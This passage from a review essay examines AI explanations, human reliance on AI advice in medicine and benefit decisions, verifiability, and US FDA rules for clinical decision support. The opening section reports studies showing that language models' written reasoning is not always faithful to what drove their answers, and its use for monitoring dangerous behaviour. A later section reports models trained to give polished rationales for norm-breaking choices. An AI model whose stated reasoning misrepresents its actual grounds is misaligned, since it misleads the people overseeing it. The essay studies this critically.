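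Unfaithful reasoning can also be found without using hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use, such as a model giving different reasoning to support the same answer to two logically opposite questions. It concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary models, but still not entirely faithful.

These studies support using written reasoning as a source of leads. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that such reasoning can remain highly informative for people watching for dangerous behaviour even when it doesn't mirror the computation. A trace containing "the earlier note suggests fraud" is worth following up, but the absence of such a sentence is very little evidence that the note had no influence. If the language model only writes up a score from a separate model, the test is simply whether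 the text accurately reports the attribution or formula and adds no other reasons.

### An account as a public commitment

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, draw on Bovens to argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers because it can't observe what goes on inside the actor. They propose treating a system's rationale the same way, even if the system produced it after the decision. People already treat officials like this. An officer who gives a claimant's earnings as her reason for refusing a claim is committed to that reason, and a tribunal can hold her to it without knowing what she was thinking.

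However, a commitment has to bind somebody, and their own experiments suggest that it can't bind the model. They trained three small language models on examples that followed or broke ordinary norms of fairness, then gave them dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that managers had chosen an unqualified candidate. In the responses that people coded by hand, one model trained on norm-breaking examples gave self-interested reasons for about 85% of its choices. When a standing instruction told it to value honesty and fairness, it gave moral reasons every time. The untrained version, given the opposite instruction, gave self-interested reasons in 85% of its responses. Whoever writes the instruction therefore decides what kind of reason the system gives.

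The norm-breaking models also stated their positions most explicitly. In 63% of its responses, the same model broke the reference norm but followed the rule it had stated, though the two automated judges agreed only weakly on whether it had followed that rule. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that a clear, consistent rationale for a harmful choice is harder to contest than a confused one. A forum that judged only the rationale the system gave would look favourably on the best-argued bad decisions.

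Their idea works better if the agency makes the commitment. Suppose the agency adopts the rationale as its own and states that it refused the claim because of the earnings and that the gap played no part. This commits it in other cases too, so a claimant with the same gap and no earnings should not face a recommendation of refusal because of the gap. If she does, the agency has broken its commitment, and a reviewer with access to many files can show it. But the agency can reliably keep the commitment only if the statement is true of the system, so the requirement of faithfulness returns. Judging an account as a commitment also gives little immediate help to the individual claimant, who sees only her own letter.

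### A simpler account that holds

An explanation can be faithful without technical detail. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, imagine a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication and displays age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. A practitioner wants to know why the change makes medical sense. They propose that software should answer in ordinary language and, "where appropriate", favor an account that is plausible in context over exhaustive detail. Their evidence comes from only six nursing staff and six AI experts in Germany, but hardly anyone would argue that the three numbers are an adequate explanation for a nurse.

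A simplified explanation is acceptable if every statement in it is true of the system and the omitted facts would not change what the recipient does next. "Your earnings and the gap in your records both raised your score" is acceptable, although it omits each factor's share and the reference population. "Your earnings raised your score" is also true, but it is not acceptable, because a claimant who isn't told about the gap would not think of calling her clinic.

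The same test applies to the medication. "The patient's kidneys are working less well, so a lower dose is safer" is a faithful explanation if kidney function moved the recommendation toward a lower dose. If the software took the sentence from a textbook and the recommendation depended mostly on the patient's age, the sentence may still be medically sound and useful to the nurse. The screen should then present it as medical background and show separately that age was the main influence. Otherwise, a nurse who knows that the patient is unusually fit for her age would not realize that this is a reason to question the dose.

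## What explanations do to the judgement of the person deciding

Even a faithful explanation improves a shared decision only if the decider uses it well. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Complementary performance is a stricter standard that requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

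These terms describe what people do, which can differ from what they feel. A benefit officer may distrust the model and still follow it because she has forty files to finish. Over-reliance can also mean failing to act. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

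Researchers don't agree on how to measure these effects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten checked only whether people's final answers followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten compared final answers with those people gave before seeing the advice, and two assessed whether the system's influence helped or harmed.

### Switching and holding firm

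An officer who follows correct advice might have given the same answer without it. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide, see the advice, and decide again. They then calculate two rates, using only the cases where the first answer differs from the advice.

- Correct-switch rate = cases in which the person was first wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right
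- Correct-hold rate = cases in which the person was first right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Their terms for the correct-switch rate and the correct-hold rate are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the system has a correct-switch rate of 100% and a correct-hold rate of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Nobody is likely to reach 100% on both, partly because some of a system's errors are random, so a person can't learn to spot them.

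A higher correct-switch rate proves little by itself. Suppose an officer and the model disagree on 100 claims, and the model is right about 60.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, officer switches | 30 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Officer right, officer holds firm | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claims decided correctly | 58 | 62 |

With explanations, she switches to the model's answer 70% of the time when it is right, up from 50%, and 50% of the time when it is wrong, up from 30%. She is 20 points more likely to accept its advice in either case, and she gets four more claims right overall only because the model is right in most of their disagreements. If the model were right about 40 of the claims and she about 60, the same change would reduce her correct decisions from 62 to 58.

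In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's advice, and the other half also saw the words that LIME identified as having influenced the model most. Highlighting these words raised the correct-switch rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The correct-hold rate fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Trust scores were nearly identical in the two groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

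Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't simply agreeing more often, because the correct-hold rate did not fall significantly. That conclusion is a little too confident, since a study of this size could miss a modest fall. They also found no complementary performance, because people with advice did not do significantly better than people alone.

In the hotel-review experiment that Buijsman cites, the researchers chose the 16 reviews each person saw so that the model was right about only half of them. The advice's failure to help is therefore less surprising than Buijsman's account suggests.

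*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which used the same two rates, found that explanations that included examples raised the correct-switch rate compared with feature attributions, but lowered the correct-hold rate compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise: the increase could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the decrease from 1.0% to 24.6%.

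Some studies can't detect this trade-off. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more would have made them more accurate. The researchers more or less concede this when they recommend that future studies include errors.

### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a more recent language model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, and fixed the advice so that it was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also read a short explanation. Participants did not record an answer before seeing the advice, so the results show only how often they followed or rejected it.

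Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%. Because Mishra and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, they report that explanations improved it, but they warn that this does not show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

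Some participants also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. They followed more of the right advice than people who did not see these verdicts, but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). When the two verdicts agreed, people took this as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had ensured that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change people's decisions.

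The most successful group, which saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts, decided 66.9% of cases correctly, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right in 75%. Across the experiment, people rejected right advice about twice as often as wrong advice, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance. An agency can't fix this by telling officers to accept every recommendation, because officers are there to catch the cases the model gets wrong.

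### A model biased on purpose

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

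Clinicians' baseline accuracy, measured on two vignettes without AI, was 73.0%. Six other vignettes included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps of the X-rays (226 people).

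| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model improved it. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit). Heat maps could therefore still reduce the harm from a biased model, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians worse off than without any AI.

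The heat maps revealed the problem by highlighting, for patients over 80, features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the model marked areas outside the lungs of a patient who did not have pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed it. An accurate but implausible explanation should have been useful here, like the word "Posting" in the program that sorted religious messages. Jabbour thinks the explanation is hard to use because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor who sees a bright patch near a rib may assume that the map is imprecise and never suspect that the model is estimating the patient's age. A faithful explanation is therefore not enough, because the person deciding also has to see why the highlighted feature matters.

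Heat maps may add little even when the model works well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with predictions and heat maps. Predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

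### Experience and training

Even experienced specialists can be misled by bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which mammogram readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI system's suggestions were incorrect. Van Zyl adds that reviews have found automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much and discount contrary evidence, even among highly experienced practitioners. Automation bias is also more common under time pressure, which affects much of the work in hospitals and benefit offices.

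AI literacy training is another common proposal. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who had received such training were still misled by a model's wrong advice. Van Zyl cites a randomised trial, possibly the same one, in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who have completed a course will catch the errors, though showing that training is useless would take a comparison with untrained physicians.

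Sánchez cautions that the overall evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. This caution also applies to the mammography experiment, which shows that wrong suggestions can mislead readers, but not how often this happens in a working clinic.

### Trials with language models

In a randomised trial in late 2023, physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The GPT-4 group scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have relied on GPT-4 too little, but it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

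Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The more recent *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes closer to a real appointment. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a version of GPT-4o. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales, along with questions to ask. In the other 120, physicians had no outside help, including reference books.

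Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, their list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain was smaller for the first diagnosis on the list (57.0% with the assistant, 47.8% without) and could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

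The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could estimate how often physicians would have made its mistakes anyway. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who couldn't. Without this comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance, although most of them might have happened regardless. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 points in the assistant's favour to 36.8 points against it. This interval is too wide to show that the assistant misled anyone or to rule out a large harmful effect.

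The assistant helped most on the hardest cases, while physicians did better without it on the easiest ones. The physicians who did worst alone seemed to gain most from it, but this may be partly due to chance, because someone who scored badly alone through bad luck would tend to score better in the other consultations even without it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for further research. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and comparing it with a physician who has no reference sources makes it look better. All the physicians who had the assistant also saw its rationales, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions.

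Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o may give wrong advice less often, but people may also check them less carefully, as the recruiters in Buijsman's example apparently did with the more accurate tool.

### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so a single unusual task affects the result less. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer's group found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis with the same result, and adds that certain kinds of explanation can cause significant over-reliance in some people.

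Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and, as Mishra and colleagues report, found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is compatible with the finding that AI assistance helps people, because physicians could improve with a model's advice and still score below the model, as participants in the used-car experiment did. The average covers AI assistance as a whole, so it does not measure what explanations contribute.

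An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Schemmer and colleagues compare five earlier experiments that tested feature attributions for individual cases. The attributions improved reliance in two experiments, worsened it in two, and made no difference in one. The later review by Raees and Papangelis, which is not a meta-analysis, reports similar results. It mostly lists feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect, and several studies in it report that explanations cause over-reliance.

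Explaining a recommendation probably does not, in general, make people better at judging it. Some kinds of explanation may still help with particular tasks, and the studies that found a benefit give some idea of which kinds and which tasks.

### When explanations helped

In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, inconsistencies in a system's explanations made people rely less on its answers, but only when those answers were incorrect. This is what an explanation should achieve, and it worked because people could see the inconsistencies without knowing how the model worked. Clinicians, by contrast, had to realise that a patch of bone indicated age. In another study, which Schemmer and colleagues list, explanations improved reliance when the system adapted them to its own confidence.

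*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found a benefit that the switch and hold rates don't capture. When laypeople interpreted radiology reports with the help of an AI system, its explanations sometimes led them to the right answer even though both their initial judgement and the system's prediction were wrong. The researchers think that explanations can make people reflect on their own decisions. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their rates because nobody relied on the advice or on their first answer. These cases could matter a great deal for a benefit claim. If a system wrongly recommends refusal because of a gap in the records, its rationale might prompt an officer to check the clinic's files, even if she had also intended to refuse.

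How people use the material on the screen also seems to matter. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the explanations more said they relied on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. These correlations are weak, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. But they fit the proposal that an explanation helps when it allows the decider to check the recommendation, and otherwise mainly makes the advice more persuasive.

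### Deciding first

Cognitive forcing changes the procedure so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. In the simplest version, they must record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved reliance, and Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but requires more effort.

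People weigh this effort against what they expect to gain. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more to them, such as when a mistake would mean sending their boss an unprofessional email rather than misclassifying the mood of a tweet. An officer gains nothing personally from finding the one wrong recommendation in a pile of files, although the claimant gains a great deal. If deciding first took two extra minutes per claim, an officer with 40 claims a day would need another 80 minutes. Without that time, she would probably enter a quick guess and wait for the model's recommendation.

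Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In the hotel-review experiment, participants answered before they saw any advice. When the advice came without explanations, they switched in fewer than a third of the cases where they were wrong and the model was right. Perhaps they would have been just as reluctant if the advice had come first. But a lender or hospital that adopts this procedure to reduce over-reliance should also check how often its staff now reject good advice.

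Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before they saw the advice, because the correct-switch and correct-hold rates require a first answer. Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing. If it reduces over-reliance as intended, these experiments underestimate how much people over-rely in an office where the recommendation is already on the screen when they open the file.

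### What written cases cannot show

Vignettes let researchers give every participant the same patient and control when the advice is wrong, so they are good for testing whether an explanation can change a judgement. They are much less useful for estimating how often it does so at work. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI predictions came from a biased model. Clinicians who met that many bad predictions on a ward might learn to distrust the system, or their hospital might remove it. If errors were rare, staff might stop looking for them.

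Poor systems do get into hospitals. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, when independent researchers tested how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without. A vignette can't show whether ward staff would have noticed the model's poor performance.

Vignette studies also lack a real person whom the decision affects. A doctor can ask a real patient another question, order a test or wait until the morning, and may have to justify the decision to the family afterwards. These differences could reduce over-reliance, while fatigue and interruptions could increase it. Participants also often differ from the people who make such decisions in practice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis recruited novices, often online, and seven used a simulated AI system.

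Some trials of AI support with real patients have had encouraging results. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported mammography screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, a system that marks suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. But these trials compared AI support with standard care, not AI with and without explanations, and the task was to detect something in an image. They therefore don't show whether a written rationale would improve the decisions of a judge or a benefit officer.

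Short experiments also don't show what happens after months of use. Sánchez and van Zyl both discuss a colonoscopy study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Van Zyl presents this as evidence that doctors lose skills, but Sánchez classes it as a preliminary sign because the study compared periods before and after the change, and the patients or clinics may have changed too. If the loss is real, doctors who have used such a system for a long time will be less able to recognise its mistakes than the participants in most of these experiments, who were new to the system they were using.

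## Whether the person deciding can check the recommendation

A person is much more likely to catch a system's mistake if checking its answer takes less work than finding the answer herself. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve shared decisions only to the extent that they let the person check whether the recommendation is correct. Improvement here means complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

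### A maze and a prognosis

Suppose a system examines a large maze and reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either search the maze herself or trust the system. If the system also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the routes that cross no walls and spend her effort on the remaining mazes. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to NP-complete problems, which are slow to solve but quick to check.

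Checkable answers are useful even from an inaccurate system. In another example, Avery sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let Avery see exactly when it is right. Avery accepts those answers and sorts the other 90% of the images alone, getting 80% of them right, for an overall accuracy of 82%.

A small change to the question can make an explanation unhelpful. If the maze has three exits and the person must say which is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show her how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that showing her this one route would not help, but showing her the shortest routes to all three exits would. Even then, she would have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit.

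Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of dying within a year, mainly because of his age, weight loss and failing kidneys. His doctor can confirm that he has lost weight, but not that he will die within a year, because that depends partly on things neither she nor the model can observe, such as whether he catches pneumonia next winter. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Even the outcome wouldn't show whether the 70% figure was right, since a patient with a 70% chance of dying may survive.

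Feature attributions usually leave people in the doctor's position because they describe how the model reached its answer. That answer may be right or wrong whether the reasons are plausible or bad. Someone who notices bad reasons still has to solve the problem from the beginning, so she saves no time.

Whether an explanation lets someone check a recommendation depends more on the question than on the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence in a trusted biography is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

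The invented benefit claim is harder to check than the maze but easier than the prognosis. An officer can confirm from the medical file that there is a gap, but not what the gap means. An explanation that names the missing months and the clinic makes checking easier, though she still has to do it herself.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability in an isolated decision. A valid route through a maze is useful even if the system found it by luck. This is right for an officer deciding one file. But checking the claimant's earnings won't show her whether the gap drove the score, and that matters for other claimants.

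### Evidence for and against the theory

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the recommendation, and in 21 of those the person and the system together failed to beat the better of the two alone. They succeeded in the other three, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence. In all five comparisons with checkable explanations, the person and the system together beat the better of the two. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were public, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

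*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Participants checked facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the facts. Some participants had the whole article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some a language model's explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs worked faster than people with the article and were about as accurate. People with the explanation were also fast but noticed fewer errors.

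This fits the theory well, since people could compare the answer with the paragraphs, while the explanation gave them an argument for it. However, the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and a model told to look for faults might have helped more.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, changed only how easy the reasoning was to follow. They asked 125 people to check worked solutions to school maths problems and find any faulty step. People who read ordinary text succeeded 73.5% of the time and took 64.7 seconds per problem. People who moved through a diagram of the solution one step at a time succeeded 85.6% of the time and took 57.9 seconds. Maths is unusually easy to check, because a reader can recalculate every line.

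Most of the evidence against the theory concerns its claim that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier studies and finds that three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they tried to detect deception. Fok and Weld count detecting fake reviews as a task where explanations don't allow verification. Explanations can apparently help a little without making an answer checkable, though people who improve this way can still do worse than the system alone.

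A newer medical experiment is consistent with the theory but doesn't really test it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for six complicated written cases. No form of AI advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than physicians made unaided. The theory would predict no gain because a doctor can't easily verify the best treatment for sepsis at the bedside, but imperfect advice could also explain the result.

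Asking users whether they can check an answer isn't enough to establish that they can. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings, and every participant said explanations helped them validate the output. People also said they were satisfied with explanations of pension advice even though they had learned nothing from the explanations.

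### The independent review condition in US law

US law uses a similar idea to decide which medical software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It exempts decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if the software meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
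2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

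Software that reads chest X-rays fails the condition on images however well it explains its results, so adding heat maps can't exempt it. Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

The agency explains its interpretation in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), published by a regulatory consultancy, the document is not binding, and developers may meet the condition on independent review in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

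- the purpose of the software, who should use it and for which patients
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their own patients
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

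These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns developers that the more their software is a "black box" to health professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will classify it as a device.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for exemption from regulation, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may be exempt, but one that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours is not, and neither is an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The FDA reasons that automation bias grows when people have no time to consider other information. It also says it will consider how automated the software is, but doesn't explain how much this will count.

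According to the National Law Review, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the condition on supporting recommendations under the 2022 version, but the FDA has now moved most of its treatment of urgency to the condition on independent review. This is more sensible, because urgency takes away the time to check a recommendation but doesn't turn it into an order. The correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference to urgency.

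The other main change goes in the opposite direction. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software to make a single recommendation. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Yet a doctor who sees one option, like the person who sees a route to only one of three exits, has less to compare it with.

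Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the changes are more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

### A cancer tool that qualifies and a depression tool that doesn't

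Two of the FDA's examples, one covering cancer drugs and the other depression, are almost identical. Each program uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then ranks approved treatments by the outcomes those studies reported.

| What the doctor can see | Cancer tool | Depression tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Yes | Yes |
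| Patient information used in the search | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| Which studies best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug label | Yes | No |
| FDA's classification | Not a device | Device |

Neither decision is urgent, and in both cases the FDA assumes the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies. The cancer tool also summarises the strength of each study, such as how many patients took part and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random. If it ranks a drug first because of a trial in people under 50, an oncologist with a patient of 78 can see this and choose another drug. A psychiatrist using the depression tool can't tell whether its ranking has the same flaw.

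Evidence about the algorithm as a whole doesn't replace this information. In a third example, developers trained a program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors can't adequately check its suggestions because they can't see which facts from the record it considers, which variables drove a suggestion, or whether the developers tested it on separate and varied data.

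The condition concerns whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, so it can be met even if a busy oncologist never opens the reports. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test with users whether such review is possible. Independent review is also less demanding than verification as Fok and Weld define it, because a doctor can examine the studies behind an estimate of long-term heart risk without being able to tell whether the estimate is right for her patient.

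### Designs that make checking easier

Source citations are the simplest design. A citation to a 60-page medical file saves an officer little time, whereas a link to the payslip and the clause on earnings lets her check both in a minute. But an excerpt can leave something out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who relied on retrieved passages missed more of the relevant information than people who searched the full text.

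Uncertainty displays show people where to focus their checking, but not whether an answer is right. Miller (2023) warns in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that showing probabilities can fix people's attention on the most likely option. Telling the officer that three months of records are missing is more useful than telling her that the model is 72% confident, because she can ask for the records.

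Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision software behaves like Bluster, and Miller wants it to work like Prudence.

His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetrical shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can look at the other two diagnoses in the same way. This is close to drawing routes to all three exits. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes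 a later working version for skin cancer images.

Miller recommends the design for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. He admits that using it will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The program measured how strongly each feature x of a house supported a price range h:

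weight of evidence = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given any other price range) ]

If a good location is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, its weight is log 3. If it is a third as common, its weight is −log 3. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, without a prediction.

The model was wrong about half of the houses. People who saw its prediction agreed with it in 73.9% of those cases, compared with 53.3% for people who saw only the evidence. When the model was right, people who saw its prediction disagreed with it 17.8% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the evidence-only group. The evidence-only group made better decisions overall and took no longer.

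That result depends on how often the model is wrong. If these rates held and the model were right more than about 76% of the time, the evidence-only design would lose more correct decisions than it gained, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price. Misleading evidence also led to errors. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw that house in the follow-up study chose medium.

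*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a different advantage of showing people evidence without a recommendation. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Neither recommendations nor evidence without a recommendation changed overall accuracy. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes, and adding explanations and signs of uncertainty lowered their threshold further. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people with no AI help, but they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for a bare recommendation.

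A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses. An officer looking for fraud would accuse more innocent claimants, though her overall accuracy might not change. A lower threshold isn't always worse. The unaided participants were very cautious, so they probably missed many real themes. But the software would have changed the officer's standard of proof without anyone deciding that it should.

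### Accurate predictions that nobody can check

Some systems may predict well even where no design can make their answers checkable, so the medical objection to requiring explanations applies equally to requiring checks. Fok and Weld partly accept this objection. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should follow the system, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

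Most experiments count reliance as appropriate only if the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld object that if two identical loan applicants receive the same prediction and only one defaults, this standard makes the lender right to trust the prediction for one and wrong to trust it for the other. They would instead ask whether the decider followed her own judgment or the AI's according to which was more likely to be right, given what she knew. On that view, a good validation record can justify relying on a prognosis.

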